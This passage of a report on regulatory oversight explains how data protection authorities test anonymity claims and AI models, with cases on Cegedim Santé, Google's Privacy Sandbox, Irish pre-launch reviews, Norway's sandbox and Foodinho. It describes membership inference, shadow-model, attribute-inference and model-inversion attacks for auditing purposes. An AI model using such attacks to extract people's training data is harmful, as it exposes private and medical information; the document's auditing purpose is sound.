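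The examiner needs the value of ε. Some versions of differential privacy also have a parameter δ (delta), which is roughly the probability that the guarantee fails. δ should be far below one divided by the number of people in the data. If a dataset covers 40,000 people and δ is 1 in 1,000, the company could publish the full records of about 40 of them and still meet the definition.

The company also has to say what counts as one person's data. If a clinic protects each visit with ε = 1, a patient who came eight times has a guarantee of only ε = 8 for all their records together. The clinic could truthfully say it uses ε = 1, but the patients with the most visits, who are often the most ill, would have the least protection.

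Finally, the examiner asks how many results the company publishes from the same data. The simplest method of counting adds up the values of ε, so a statistic published weekly with ε = 1 reaches a total of 52 in a year. Better methods give lower totals, but the total still grows. If users can query the data, someone could ask the same question 100 times and average the answers, which would cut the typical error to about a tenth.

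Differential privacy does not prevent people from learning about groups, and the law does not require that either. The EDPB considers a bank that learns from old loan records which kinds of borrower tend to default, then uses the pattern to make a prediction about a new customer. The prediction is personal data about her, but it does not make the old records personal, since she was never in them. To find out whether an inference depends on someone's own record, the Board suggests producing the data again without that record and checking whether the inference still works. This is close to the comparison in the definition of ε. The test requires the original data, so an authority loses its most direct check if the controller has already deleted them.

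### Testing an AI model

An AI model is harder to inspect than a table because it contains no rows. It consists of numbers that the developer adjusted during training until the model gave good answers. Models sometimes memorise individual training examples, and a membership inference test checks for signs of this by trying to determine whether a particular person's data were used in training. If the model was trained on data from psychiatric patients, confirming that someone's data were used would be enough to reveal that they had been a psychiatric patient.

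The simplest version relies on the model's confidence. A diagnostic model might answer "ill, 99.8%" for one patient's record and "ill, 85%" for another's. Models tend to give higher confidence for records they were trained on, so the examiner guesses that the first patient was in the training data. *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026), guidance from the French authority, CNIL, gives the example of a model that recognises household appliances from electricity use. If only a few homes in the training data had a certain appliance, the model's confidence may be noticeably higher for those homes than for others that have it, which would reveal which homes supplied the data.

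A stronger version of the test uses shadow models. The examiner trains several models similar to the company's, knowing which records went into each. The examiner then trains a small program to recognise how such models respond differently to records they have seen and records they have not. Finally, the examiner applies this program to the company's model.

In another attack, attribute inference, the attacker knows part of someone's record, such as age, sex and postcode, and tries different values for the missing part, such as income, until the model becomes unusually confident. Model inversion can reconstruct a face from a face recognition model. The attacker starts with random pixels, has the model score how likely the picture is to show a particular person, and changes the pixels step by step to raise the score. According to CNIL's *Appel à manifestation d'intérêt (AMI)* (2026), a call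 for volunteers to test its auditing software, the result is often blurred but recognisable.

### What a membership test can prove

Membership tests can also check a claim of differential privacy. If a company trained its model with a guarantee of ε and δ = 0, no attack can have a true positive rate above e^ε times its false positive rate. The true positive rate is the share of training records the attack correctly flags, and the false positive rate is the share of other records it flags by mistake.

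Suppose a company claims differential privacy with ε = 1. The examiner runs an attack on 1,000 records from the training data and 1,000 comparable records that the company held back at random. The attack flags 60 of the first group and 10 of the second as training data, so its true positive rate is 6% and its false positive rate is 1%. With ε = 1 and a false positive rate of 1%, the true positive rate should be at most 2.7%, so the claim looks false.

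However, both rates are estimates from small samples. Allowing for a normal margin of error, the true positive rate could be as low as 4.6% and the false positive rate as high as 1.8%, only 2.5 times less. That is still compatible with ε = 1. If the examiner repeats the test with 10,000 records of each kind and gets the same percentages, the ratio is at least about 4.6, and the company's claim is very hard to defend. (This treats the records as independent, which is a simplification when they all come from one model.)

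If the attack had flagged 1% of both groups, the examiner would have learned only that this attack failed, and a better one might succeed. The test can therefore refute a claimed ε but cannot confirm it. Confirming it requires a mathematical analysis of the training method and a check that the code implements the method correctly. The EDPB likewise accepts successful tests against known attacks only as evidence that a model resists those attacks.

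If the training records date from 2023 and the comparison records from 2025, the attack may only be detecting the year. A company could also make its model look safer by giving the examiner a list of training records without the unusual ones, which models tend to memorise first, so an authority should choose the sample itself.

### The cost in data, access and computing

Recent work has made these tests easier to run. *PrivacyGuard* (Melis, 2025) presents a freely available framework that includes membership inference, extraction and reconstruction attacks, and that others can extend with new ones. Privacy Meter, an older tool listed in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, installs with one command and works with common machine-learning software. Since the software is free, most of the cost of testing comes from other things.

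The examiner needs the training records, or at least a reliable sample of them, which only the developer has. Outside researchers usually have to guess what the records were, but an authority can demand them under Article 58 of the GDPR. It can therefore run better tests on a commercial model than most academics could.

The examiner's access to the model also matters, because someone who sees only its final answers is limited to the weaker attacks. The more internal values the examiner has, the more an attack can exploit. The CNIL asked its volunteers whether they could provide such values, including the model's raw scores, its error on each record, and the gradients, which show how a change in the model would alter that error.

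The computing time a test needs depends mainly on how long the model takes to train. Suppose a thorough test uses 100 shadow models. If a credit-scoring model trains in one minute, training all 100 takes less than two hours on an ordinary computer. If an image model takes ten hours on one graphics processor, training all 100 takes 1,000 hours, which is about six weeks on one processor or four days on ten. Training even one full copy of a large language model is far beyond any authority's budget, so examiners have to test it with prompts, examine its internal values, or make copies by repeating only the last stage of training.

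### What counts as proof that a model is anonymous

Developers have a strong reason to call their models anonymous, because the GDPR then does not apply to the model itself. In Opinion 28/2024 (December 2024), the EDPB told authorities not to assume that a model trained on personal data is anonymous. *Auditing Privacy in Machine Learning*, by Bellet (2025) of the French institute Inria, draws the same conclusion from the technical literature.

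To show that a model is anonymous under the opinion, a developer has to show that two things are very unlikely for every person in the training data: that somebody could extract their personal data directly from the model, and that the model would reveal such data in its answers, whether or not the user was trying to obtain it. A model built to give out personal data, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice, cannot be anonymous.

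The evidence an authority should look for falls into several groups:

- how the developer chose its sources and removed personal data before training
- whether the training method limits memorisation, for example through differential privacy
- reviews of the code, which show whether the developer built what it had planned
- attack tests, including who ran them, when, how, and with what results
- the impact assessment and any advice from the data protection officer
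- the amount of training data compared with the size of the model, since a large model trained on little data can memorise more of it

No single item on the list is conclusive, and authorities may accept other evidence. They may also apply a higher standard to a model that anyone can download than to one that only a company's employees can use.

If the authority cannot confirm from the documents that the developer took effective measures, it may conclude that the developer has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance. This rule helps authorities with few engineers, because a lawyer can notice that test results are missing and the authority can act without extracting anyone's data from the model. The rule is less useful when a developer submits a long, competent-looking report on weak tests. Recognizing the problem takes technical knowledge, for example that an attack using only a model's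 final answers is a poor test if anyone can download the model's internal values.

The CNIL has turned the opinion into a procedure for developers. They first look for warning signs, including names, photographs, rare cases or duplicates in the training data, and the lack of a formal guarantee such as differential privacy. In most cases they then need to run attack tests, which should start with the easiest and move to harder ones. Once an attack succeeds, they may stop and treat all their training data as extractable, or continue testing to find out which data are actually at risk.

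One of the CNIL's examples is a hospital that adapts a language model to write medical reports. The developer trained the model first on public web pages, then on pseudonymised patient reports. Simple prompts extract personal data from the web pages but none from the patient reports. The hospital can either assume that data from the patient reports can be extracted too, or test this with stronger attacks. The model is not anonymous in either case, but the safeguards it needs depend heavily on whether patient data can be extracted.

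A developer can also put a model that memorises data inside a system with filters and restricted access, and argue that use of the whole system falls outside the GDPR. The CNIL always expects a developer making this argument to test the system against attacks, including attempts to access the model itself. If someone later extracts data, the developer is not necessarily at fault, provided its analysis was sound and the new attack was unforeseeable. But the CNIL may still require the developer to retrain or withdraw the model.

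### PANAME, a shared testing tool

In June 2025 the CNIL, Inria, ANSSI and PEReN started PANAME (Privacy Auditing of AI Models), an 18-month project to build common testing software. Inria leads the research programme involved, ANSSI is the French cybersecurity agency, and PEReN is a government unit that analyses digital platforms. CNIL's *PANAME* (2025), the launch notice, links the project to Opinion 28/2024, since developers who want to show that a model is anonymous will very often need attack tests.

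According to the CNIL, existing tests were hard for companies to use because the research was scattered, the accompanying code often needed a lot of work before it would run on a commercial system, and there was no standard way to carry out a test. In spring 2026 the partners looked for unpaid volunteers to try out the software. On the application form, they asked applicants what computing power they had, how many working days they could spare, and whether they could supply shadow models and, if not, what the main obstacle was.

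CNIL, Inria, PEReN and ANSSI published the first version of PANAME, an open-source library, on 7 December 2026 (Lausson, 2026, *C'est quoi PANAME, ce nouvel outil français qui attaque les IA*). It covers connecting to the model, preparing the data, running the attacks, measuring the risk and writing a report, according to Data Governance Signal's *CNIL, Inria, PEReN and ANSSI release PANAME, an open-source library*. The attacks include membership inference, attribute inference and reconstruction. They work on models whose internals the tester can inspect and on models available only through an online interface. About thirty companies tried the software before its release. The partners warn that a negative result does not prove that a model is safe.

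PANAME is primarily for developers, but an authority could run the same software during an inspection and compare its results with the company's. Smaller authorities stand to gain most, because the code is public and somebody else maintains it. The main drawback of a standard tool is that developers may adjust their models until they pass its tests. An authority can reduce this risk by choosing the test records itself and adding attacks that the developer did not expect. Both require some expertise, so PANAME saves an authority programming time, but the authority still needs someone who understands the results.

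### What an authority can do itself

The table below gives rough estimates of the work for one fairly simple case. The estimates assume that the controller cooperates and exclude legal work and computing time.

| Test | Access needed | Skills | Working hours | In-house? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting small or uniform groups in a file | The released file | Basic data analysis | 4–8 | Yes |
| Reversing codes | The file and the method used to make the codes | Programming, some cryptography | 4–16 | Yes |
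| Linking the file to other data | The file, the original records, and data an attacker might have | Statistics and data matching | 40–80 | Yes, with an experienced analyst |
| Checking a differential privacy claim on paper | ε, δ, what counts as one person's data, the number of releases | Knowledge of differential privacy | 8–24 | Yes, after training |
| Checking the code behind the claim | The source code and a working copy | Specialist in differential privacy | 80–160 | Usually with outside help |
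| Simple membership inference | The model's confidence scores, training records and comparable others | Machine learning | 24–60 | Yes, with a data scientist |
| Membership inference with shadow models | The above, plus the training code, similar data and computing power | Experience with attacks on models | 120–240 | Small models only |
| Extracting data from a large language model | Prompts at least, preferably the model and its training data | Specialist in language models | 40 for a first look, several hundred for a thorough test | First look only |

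The EDPB notes that most known techniques for identifying people run on ordinary computers in a reasonable time, and it expects AI agents to further reduce the resources needed. This makes it harder for a controller to argue that an attack would take disproportionate effort, and easier for an authority to run the same attack itself.

The three file tests together take about 50 to 100 hours. An analyst who did them full time, working 1,680 hours a year, could examine between 16 and 35 files like the hospital's. An authority with only two technical specialists, as some had in 2020, could examine a few each year if it kept complaints from taking up their time. Later files would go faster because it could reuse its scripts.

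Tests with shadow models and detailed code reviews are better suited to a common laboratory or the EDPB's pool of outside experts, which could start from PANAME. The authority's own staff would still have to obtain the right records from the company and explain to a court why a ratio of 4.6 contradicts a promise of 2.7.

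## Privacy tools and new products that authorities have examined

In its case against Cegedim Santé, a French medical software company, the CNIL used a spreadsheet to test a claim that data was anonymous. The test took little time, but almost five years passed between the inspection and the final court ruling.

### Cegedim Santé's patient data

About 25,000 medical practices and 500 health centres use Cegedim Santé's software. The company offered some doctors a discount on one program, Crossway, if they joined its "observatory" and let it collect data from their patients' files. It passed the data to clients that carried out health studies. According to the CNIL's sanction decision, *Délibération SAN-2024-013 du 5 septembre 2024* (2024), the data included each patient's year of birth, sex, occupation, region, consultation dates, diagnoses, test results and prescriptions. The data didn't include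 names, but each patient had a code that stayed the same for as long as they saw the same doctor. The company regarded the data as anonymous, so it never asked for the CNIL's authorisation, which French law requires for many health databases.

CNIL staff inspected the company's offices in March 2021 and later obtained more material. The rapporteur, the commissioner who prepared the case, opened a few rows of data in Excel and used the company's list of what its codes meant to follow the medical care of a 12-year-old with a long-term illness. He used no outside information and did not learn the child's name.

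The company objected that he had only isolated a record, and that identifying the child would require knowing that the child was in the data and that no other patient fitted the description. The argument is serious because the legal question is whether identification is reasonably likely. The CNIL replied that EU case law does not require proof that anyone has been identified, and that others could combine the full data, which were much richer than the extract, with sources such as location data. The company also held a table linking the doctors' codes to their names, and knowing a patient's doctor narrows the search considerably.

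The company submitted a report in which an outside expert called the data anonymous but found a k-anonymity of 1, meaning that at least one patient was unique. The expert had also estimated how likely the data were to reach someone able to put names to them. The CNIL answered that good security does not make personal data anonymous. The company had not analysed the risk of identification until October 2023, and even then it combined only year of birth, sex and whether the patient had children. The CNIL did not have to measure the risk, because the company had to show that it was negligible.

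The CNIL had inspected a predecessor of the company in 2012 and closed the matter in 2014 with a letter that mentioned the patients' anonymity and recommended some security measures. The company cited this letter in its defence. The CNIL replied that in 2014 "anonymity" had meant only the absence of directly identifying details, and that controllers must reassess their systems as the law develops. That is a fair legal answer, but the authority had still examined an earlier version of the collection and let it continue.

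In September 2024 the CNIL fined Cegedim Santé €800,000, partly for a function of its software described in *Commercial prospecting*, the EDPB's summary of the decision. Whenever a participating doctor looked up a patient's health reimbursements for the past year, the software downloaded them into the patient's file, and the company could collect them.

The CNIL also fined two other companies in the group a total of €1 million. By March 2021, one of the group's two databases held 13.4 million consultations linked to 4 million patient codes, according to Ravia and Hammer's *France's High Court Clarifies the Boundary Between Pseudonymization and Anonymization* (2026). France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, rejected all three companies' appeals in February 2026. Like the draft EU guidelines on anonymisation, the court required the risk of identification to be insignificant,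 according to its *Jurisprudence des formations contentieuses du Conseil d'État* (2026). The ruling is consistent with *EDPS v SRB*, according to HSF Kramer's *French Supreme Court rules on pseudonymisation vs anonymisation*. The recipient in that case had no key to the codes, whereas the Cegedim companies held detailed care histories and the doctors' identifiers.

Cegedim Santé had meanwhile changed its system. In 2022 it stopped collecting occupation and region and made height and weight less precise. In mid-2024 it left the data flow, and the doctors' software now sends data directly to another company's database. The CNIL did not decide whether the reduced data were anonymous, because its inspection had not covered them, and it invited the company to ask for advice. Deciding whether the reduced data were anonymous would have been harder, but probably more useful to other companies.

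The case is good evidence that an authority can refute a weak claim of anonymity with ordinary software, but weaker evidence of what a small authority could do, because few can assign a case to someone who publishes on the subject. The second rapporteur, Claude Castelluccia, had co-written an article on identification risk that the company quoted against him. The CNIL has since fined IQVIA, another health data company, €5 million over pseudonymised data. ActuIA's *The CNIL Fines IQVIA €5 Million* reports that none of the pharmacies inspected had told customers that the pharmacy was passing on their data.

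### Google's Privacy Sandbox

The UK's data protection authority, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), examined Google's Privacy Sandbox, a set of privacy tools, while Google was still designing it. The tools would replace third-party cookies, which Google planned to remove from its Chrome browser, and let advertisers choose and measure adverts with less tracking. Third-party cookies are small files that companies other than the website being visited place on a person's device, and advertisers use them to follow people from site to site.

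The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, feared that the change would harm advertising companies that relied on cookies while Google kept its own data about users. In February 2022 it accepted legally binding commitments from Google, which required the company to involve both the CMA and the ICO in designing the tools (CMA, 2025). The ICO (2022) welcomed the commitments, saying that consumers benefit when organisations consider privacy and competition together. Data protection law alone would not have given the ICO this role, since the ICO has no general power to approve products in advance.

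Topics, for example, is one of the tools that authorities have reviewed. Each week Chrome would work out a person's top five interests from the names of the websites they had visited, using a list of 469 topics that left out sensitive ones. An advertising company could then ask for up to three topics, one for each of the past three weeks.

In April, the CMA (2024) published the ICO's preliminary findings, including that the consent screen might not tell people clearly enough how companies would use their data. The tool also did not prevent companies from using the topics for purposes other than advertising or keeping them for longer than three weeks. A company that saved one new topic a week about a regular visitor to a site would have 52 after a year, a much more distinctive profile than the three topics the tool supplied at any one time.

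In November the CMA (2024) identified another problem, with registration. Companies had to enrol before using the tools, and the limits on data applied to each enrolment. Google let companies enrol more than once if they could justify it, but using enrolments together could get around the limits. The ICO had found this by talking to Google and reading the published list of enrolments.

According to the CMA, the ICO compared the tools with its published expectations for online advertising and considered how likely companies were to misuse the tools, given the industry's record. This is a sound way to find missing safeguards, but it does not measure how many people a company could recognise from their topics. The regulators seem to have relied on Google for that. The CMA accepted one week as a reasonable period for calculating topics because Google had chosen it after assessing the risk of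 identification.

Google agreed to rewrite the consent screen and the guidance for developers. It also proposed a three-week consultation before major changes, outside appeals against some of its decisions, and an annual report to both regulators on tracking risks. Other privacy problems were harder to fix because tighter technical limits could have hurt Google's competitors. In most of these cases, the CMA held the companies using the tools responsible for following the law.

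In July 2024 Google announced that, instead of removing third-party cookies, it would let users choose whether to keep them. In April 2025 it dropped the planned prompt for that choice, and in October it retired several of the tools, including Topics. The CMA released Google from its commitments the same day, although all 15 respondents to its consultation opposed this. The CMA argued that its competition concerns had depended on Google removing the cookies.

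The review therefore improved tools that Google then abandoned, and the cookies they were meant to replace are still in use. The ICO's influence depended on a competition case and ended with it, though the ICO can still take action against Google or advertisers that break data protection law. The public saw its assessment only through the CMA's reports, and someone later asked the ICO for the original.

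### Ireland's reviews before launch

Ireland's Data Protection Commission reviews planned products before they reach the European market, without binding commitments of this kind. It works mostly on paper and recommends changes. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes this work as a voluntary "quasi-regulatory sandbox", separate from formal inquiries.

Between 2021 and 2025, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) reviewed about 180 AI products and services from companies including Apple, Google, Microsoft and TikTok. It read thousands of pages of documents and made recommendations in most of the reviews. AI now accounts for a quarter of the DPC's dealings with controllers, and generative AI for 79% of that share, according to Linkomies in *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*.

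The Data Protection Commission had 1,222 supervision contacts across all sectors in 2025, including 498 with the multinational technology sector, according to its annual report for that year. The authority started more than half of its direct contacts with technology companies, so it may contact a company that has not approached it.

OpenAI told the authority in February 2025 that it planned to launch ChatGPT Agent in the EU. The product carries out tasks for a user, such as comparing flight prices or booking a table, and is trained to ask before taking significant steps. The authority read the impact assessment and asked for a technical demonstration of the system behind the product to see the safeguards OpenAI had described. It then recommended clearer information for users. OpenAI revised its help pages and warned users in a new notice to keep an eye on the agent because they were giving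 it significant authority to act for them. The product launched in the EU in July 2025.

A demonstration is better than a document because investigators can ask questions and see whether a safeguard exists, but it is a weak test of how reliably the safeguard works. If the agent failed to ask for confirmation in one booking out of 50, a demonstration of ten bookings would show no failures 82% of the time. Investigators would need to choose the tasks themselves and watch about 150 bookings to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

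The annual report describes three other reviews in enough detail to compare them with OpenAI's.

| Product | Company informed or approached the authority | Start in the EU | Changes the authority reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's facial recognition to detect scam adverts that misuse celebrities' pictures | September 2024 | March 2025 | Clearer notices and help pages |
| OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent | February 2025 | July 2025 | Clearer notices and help pages |
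| Etsy's customer support chatbot | March 2025 | September 2025 | A link to a help page, and storage periods in the privacy policy |
| LinkedIn's training of AI on members' data | March 2025 | November 2025 (planned) | Less data from a shorter period, filters for sensitive content, better exclusion of under-18s, clearer notices |

Only LinkedIn is reported to have changed how it would use the data, while the other three companies changed what they told people. This fits the wider pattern, as 72% of the supervision unit's decisions involved transparency, according to *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* (Woollacott, 2026). Clear notices matter, and the GDPR requires them before processing starts, but they are also the easiest thing for a reviewer to judge from documents and for a company to change shortly before a launch.

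The authority achieved more over Meta's plan to train its language model on public posts by adults on Facebook and Instagram. Meta paused the plan in June 2024 at the authority's request. Meta later gave users longer notice and an easier way to object, and updated how it removes identifying details and filters the data and the model's answers. The annual report does not describe any test of whether the filters work. The authority instead required Meta to assess its own safeguards and report back after a training run.

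### Norway's regulatory sandbox

A regulatory sandbox is a scheme in which an organisation develops a project with a regulator's help. Norway's data protection authority, Datatilsynet, opened one for AI in autumn 2020. The OECD's *Regulatory Sandbox on AI* (2025) lists helping businesses understand the data protection rules among the sandbox's aims.

Norway's welfare agency, NAV, wanted to predict which people on sick leave would still need follow-up two months later, so that advisers could avoid unnecessary meetings. Datatilsynet's *NAV* explains that the project was meant to clarify whether using AI in this way was lawful. In another project, the hospital trust Helse Bergen wanted to identify patients likely to return to hospital soon after discharge, and Datatilsynet worked with it on how to design such a tool to comply with the law. Datatilsynet was involved earlier than the regulator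 in a typical Irish review, where the company usually arrives with a product.

The consultancy Agenda Kaupang evaluated the scheme in *Evaluering av Datatilsynet sandkasse for kunstig intelligens* (2023), with help from an academic at the University of Agder. Datatilsynet commissioned the evaluation, so it is not fully independent evidence. An evaluation of this kind can show whether participants received useful advice, but showing whether patients were better protected would require comparing the projects with similar ones outside the sandbox.

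Sandboxes may help the authority as much as the participants. After a year and a half, Datatilsynet's staff said they were having discussions about AI that they could only have dreamed of a year before, because they had had to learn about the technology, its design and the business behind it. An authority that cannot afford many engineers might gain some technical capacity this way, although a few chosen projects will not prepare it for a company that refuses to cooperate.

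### Engagement or sanction

The best argument for early engagement is that companies can still easily change their decisions. LinkedIn could leave out data before training its models, whereas removing data from a finished model may mean training it again. Cegedim Santé's clients had received the data long before the CNIL fined the company. Early engagement also covers more products than formal inquiries do. Ireland's authority reviewed about 36 AI products a year on average, but concluded only four large-scale inquiries in 2025.

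Dale Sunderland, one of Ireland's three data protection commissioners, says companies have mostly accepted the authority's recommendations (Law Society of Ireland, *Box-tickers will find AI Office regime 'challenging'*). That may mean the authority is persuasive, or that it asks for little. Outsiders cannot tell which, because they do not see the impact assessments or the recommendations in full.

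Critics also have reason to worry that the authority may get too close to the companies, since a reviewer who has spent months improving a product may find it harder to condemn later. The Irish authority guards against this by stating that it "has not approved or found compliant" the AI training at LinkedIn and Meta. The statement leaves it free to act against them, and the Cegedim case shows why that is wise, since a company can bring up an old letter ten years later. But users are left with a product that the authority has reviewed and allowed to go ahead without finding it lawful.

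Informal reviews also weaken the position of other countries' authorities, because a review that ends in recommendations produces no draft decision for them to object to. The Irish authority says it consults the others regularly, but they have no right to a binding decision if they disagree with its advice.

The Irish model has some force because companies know that the authority can open an inquiry, as it did in April 2025 over X's use of Europeans' data to train AI. A voluntary review works better when the alternative is worse for the company, so engagement depends partly on sanctions. Unlike engagement, sanctions also produce public decisions that companies can challenge in court. The court's ruling on the Cegedim decision now binds the CNIL and guides every other company that sells health data.

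These cases don't show how often either approach works. Authorities usually publish the breaches they punish and the reviews they consider successful, so claims of anonymity that held up when checked, and products that caused harm despite a review, are less likely to appear. The cases do show what each kind of access led to. The CNIL had actual records and could refute the company's claim. The Irish authority had documents and a demonstration, and OpenAI mainly changed what it told users.

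Secrecy would be the easiest problem to fix. Datatilsynet already publishes accounts of its sandbox projects. Within five months of starting to train on members' data, LinkedIn had to report to the Irish authority on how well its safeguards worked. If the authority published such reports, without the trade secrets, researchers could at least check whether the filters do what the company promised.

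## Inspections of decision systems and sanctions for poor explanations

Foodinho runs the Glovo food delivery service in Italy. Riders book shifts in an app, and the company's software decides who may book first and who gets each order. Italy's data protection authority has inspected the company twice and fined it both times. The second decision, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024), describes what the inspectors looked at and how the company replied, so it shows how an authority examines a decision system.

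### The fines of 2021

Inspectors first visited Foodinho in July 2019, and the authority fined it €2.6 million in June 2021. The company then had about 19,000 riders, according to the payments news site PYMNTS. According to the legal news service JD Supra, Foodinho had not properly explained how its system managed orders, and had not ensured that its algorithm for rating riders' performance gave correct results. Riders had no procedure for challenging a decision or asking a human to review it. Foodinho had also failed to carry out impact assessments.

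Six weeks later the authority fined Deliveroo €2.5 million. IAPP's *Garante serves up 2.5M euro fine over gig worker privacy* reports that the authority objected to the lack of transparency in the algorithms that managed about 8,000 riders, and to location tracking that went beyond its purpose. A court in Bologna had already found Deliveroo's shift booking system discriminatory on 31 December 2020, the first such ruling by an Italian judge. Nardocci (2021) sees the authority's two decisions as following the court's approach.

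Foodinho challenged its fine, and in April 2022 a Milan court annulled the authority's decision because it believed it had no power to change the amount instead, according to the law article *Sanzioni privacy e poteri del giudice*. The Court of Cassation, Italy's highest civil court, overturned that judgment in September 2023 and sent the case back. Foodinho did not pursue it, so the authority's decision became final more than two years after it was issued. The second inspection took place entirely within the 17 months when the decision stood annulled.

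### Six days of inspection

On 1 October 2022 a Glovo rider died in a traffic accident in Florence while making a delivery. Two days later the company sent a message to his account saying it had deactivated the account because he had not respected the terms and conditions. After newspapers reported this, the authority opened a case on its own initiative and sent in a specialist privacy unit of Italy's financial police. The officers made three two-day visits, in December 2022, around 1 March 2023 and in July 2023.

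The inspectors collected Foodinho's contracts, several versions of its privacy notice, training slides, and lists of its reasons for blocking or deactivating riders. The company's only impact assessment at the time covered the facial recognition it used to check riders' identities. After each visit, Foodinho had to answer the remaining questions in writing.

The officers also questioned the people who ran the system. The employee who had deactivated the dead rider's account was acting on a manager's instruction and did not know how the system generated the email, because the parent company in Spain handled that. In a chat log, the manager suggested doing the same as for "the others", so the company had probably treated similar cases this way before.

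At the inspectors' request, Glovo's head of operations opened the live platform. A map showed the position of riders in any city in the world where Glovo operated, and clicking on a rider brought up a phone number, identity documents and past deliveries. The platform still held the documents of riders whose accounts had closed, going back to 2016. Staff who closed an account had to pick a reason from a fixed list that did not include death, so they had chosen "other" when a rider died. A Glovo analyst also counted 6,369 account deactivations and 53,861 blocks in Italy in 2022 for the inspectors. Riders could usually lift a block by taking a specific step, such as paying in the cash they had collected.

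In July the inspectors examined what data the app exchanged with the company's servers and opened the database tables behind it. They tried the links to the privacy notice as a rider would and found that the one under the login form was broken.

They could then compare all this with what Foodinho had told its riders and the authority.

| What Foodinho stated | What the inspectors found | Main evidence |
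|---|---|---|
| It located riders only while they were making deliveries | It also collected locations when the app ran in the background and, until August 2023, when the app was closed | The app's data flows and the company's own technical reports |
| It took no automated decisions | Software alone set scores, assigned orders and blocked accounts | The live platform and data on shifts |
| Refused orders and bad ratings never cost riders in Italy their accounts | Staff had recorded both as reasons for disconnecting riders | A data file behind the company's expert report |
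| Outside call centres only registered and assisted riders | Call centre staff had also deactivated accounts | The same data file |
| A human error caused the message to the dead rider | The system sent that message at every change of status | Staff statements and the company's letters |

The authority, using the documents alone, could have criticised the notices as unclear, but it would have missed most of these contradictions. Two of them came from a file that Foodinho had supplied to support its own case.

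The inspection was less thorough on the scoring. The authority describes no test in which inspectors changed a rider's data to check that the score responded correctly, and it relied on the company's account of the formula.

### What the score did to riders

Foodinho gave each rider an "excellence score" from 0 to 5, based on the last 28 days of work, with recent days counting for more. The score combined the number of deliveries, customer ratings, work in the busiest shifts (mostly Saturday and Sunday evenings) and attendance, which fell when a rider booked a shift and did not turn up. The weights differed between cities. In Florence they were 45% for deliveries, 33% for customer ratings, 17% for busy shifts and 5% for attendance.

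Leaving that last detail aside, a Florence rider with 3 for deliveries, 4 for customer ratings, 1 for busy shifts and 5 for attendance would have

Score = 0.45 × 3 + 0.33 × 4 + 0.17 × 1 + 0.05 × 5 = 3.09

Working every busy shift would raise the score to 3.77. A fall in attendance from 5 to 0 would lower it by only 0.25. A rider who knew the four factors but not their weights might worry about a missed shift when giving up a Saturday evening could lower the score more.

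The company also rescaled each factor to the range of results in the city. If the lowest customer rating in Florence was 4 and the highest was 5, a rider with 4.2 received 1 out of 5. If the lowest rating then rose to 4.1, the same 4.2 would receive about 0.6. This complicates any counterfactual explanation, because "you would have had priority with a rating of 4.5" is true only if other riders' ratings stay the same. During the proceedings Foodinho proposed to drop the rescaling.

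Foodinho argued that its scoring of riders was not an automated decision because riders were free to choose their shifts. But the score determined who could book first when new shifts opened, on Mondays and Thursdays at 4 p.m. The authority obtained data on how full each shift was and found that some shifts in Rome and Milan filled up every day, so riders with low scores lost work. The company had undermined its own argument by explaining that it penalised no-shows because they harmed other riders who could have booked the shift.

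Labour courts came to similar conclusions. In November 2023 a Palermo court ruled that three of the four factors (deliveries, busy shifts and attendance) were discriminatory. In March 2024 a Turin court held that the scoring was fully automated. The authority also relied on the SCHUFA judgment to interpret "decision" broadly.

The authority accepted that the company might need automated decisions to perform its contracts with riders, but objected that riders lacked the safeguards the GDPR requires in that case. For example, riders could complain about customer ratings but could not see which customer or order a rating came from, so they had little to base a complaint on.

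### The flaws in the company's expert report

Foodinho's main defence was that its staff made the important decisions or supervised them, and it submitted an expert report to show this. The inspectors had the data and the database query behind it, and the authority found several faults in the report.

The expert had counted 198 manual changes by staff to scores and shifts in one week across the whole country. But those were corrections, and the authority wanted to know who assigned the scores originally. The number was also very small for a company with thousands of riders at work.

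The expert had also concluded that people could have handled the deactivations because there were so few. The expert counted 3,768 over 295 days, or about 13 a day. The analyst's count for the whole of 2022 averages more than 17 a day, and the authority also counted the blocks, nearly 150 a day. The expert's averages for the checks on new riders' documents hid peaks when the system approved more documents than the expert considered humanly possible.

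The most serious fault was in the query the expert used to find out whether people or software had deactivated riders. It selected only records containing a staff member's email address. This excluded any account the system had closed by itself, so the result would have shown human involvement whatever the truth was.

Noticing this required reading the query, which takes basic knowledge of databases and perhaps an hour. An authority without someone able to do this would have had a professional report that supported the company on the central question.

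The authority held that Foodinho had not shown meaningful human involvement in at least some kinds of deactivation, though it did not claim to have proved that software closed every account. One rule, for example, flagged riders who booked two shifts on different days in under a second, which suggested that they were using a program. A person has little to weigh in such a case, and Foodinho could reasonably say that a human check would add nothing. The GDPR allows automation here, but only if the rider can afterwards contest the result, for instance by arguing that the time stamps were wrong.

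### What outside researchers added

The July 2023 visit followed a report that the authority had received 19 days earlier. The authority does not name the sender, but the date and subject fit the work of Tracking Exposed, a group of researchers who had reverse-engineered the Glovo riders' app. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Food delivery service Glovo*, the researchers found that the app sent riders' phone numbers, email addresses and locations to outside companies even when the test user was not working. They also found a second rating, different from the excellence score, that the app did not show to riders, and suspected that Glovo used it to evaluate riders. Glovo declined to comment on this rating to AlgorithmWatch.

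The inspectors confirmed the data flows. Foodinho admitted that Google Maps collected riders' positions outside their shifts. While preparing its answers to the authority, it also discovered that a marketing service called Braze had been receiving precise locations because nobody had turned off a setting. Old code that sent data to Google was still in the app.

The hidden rating was less troubling than the researchers had feared. Company staff could not at first explain it. The inspectors searched the databases and queried the app's server, which returned a rating of 4.5. Foodinho explained that the rating belonged to a business model it did not use in Italy, and that every rider had automatically received 4.5 since 2021. The authority still found a breach because the company held meaningless and inaccurate data about people. Foodinho deleted the value in January 2024.

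The researchers could see what data left a phone, but only someone with access to the company's databases could find out what the company did with a number. Without the researchers, the inspectors might not have known to look for the rating.

Digital Freedom Fund's *Unlawful location monitoring of Glovo riders* reports that the researchers had previously sent the authority an informal warning, in 2022. The authority rejected it because the data were too old, and they had to repeat the analysis in 2023. The fund supported the work with €44,500. The authority had a legitimate reason, since an app can change with every update, but most people who find a problem would not repeat the work.

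### The decision of 2024 and what followed

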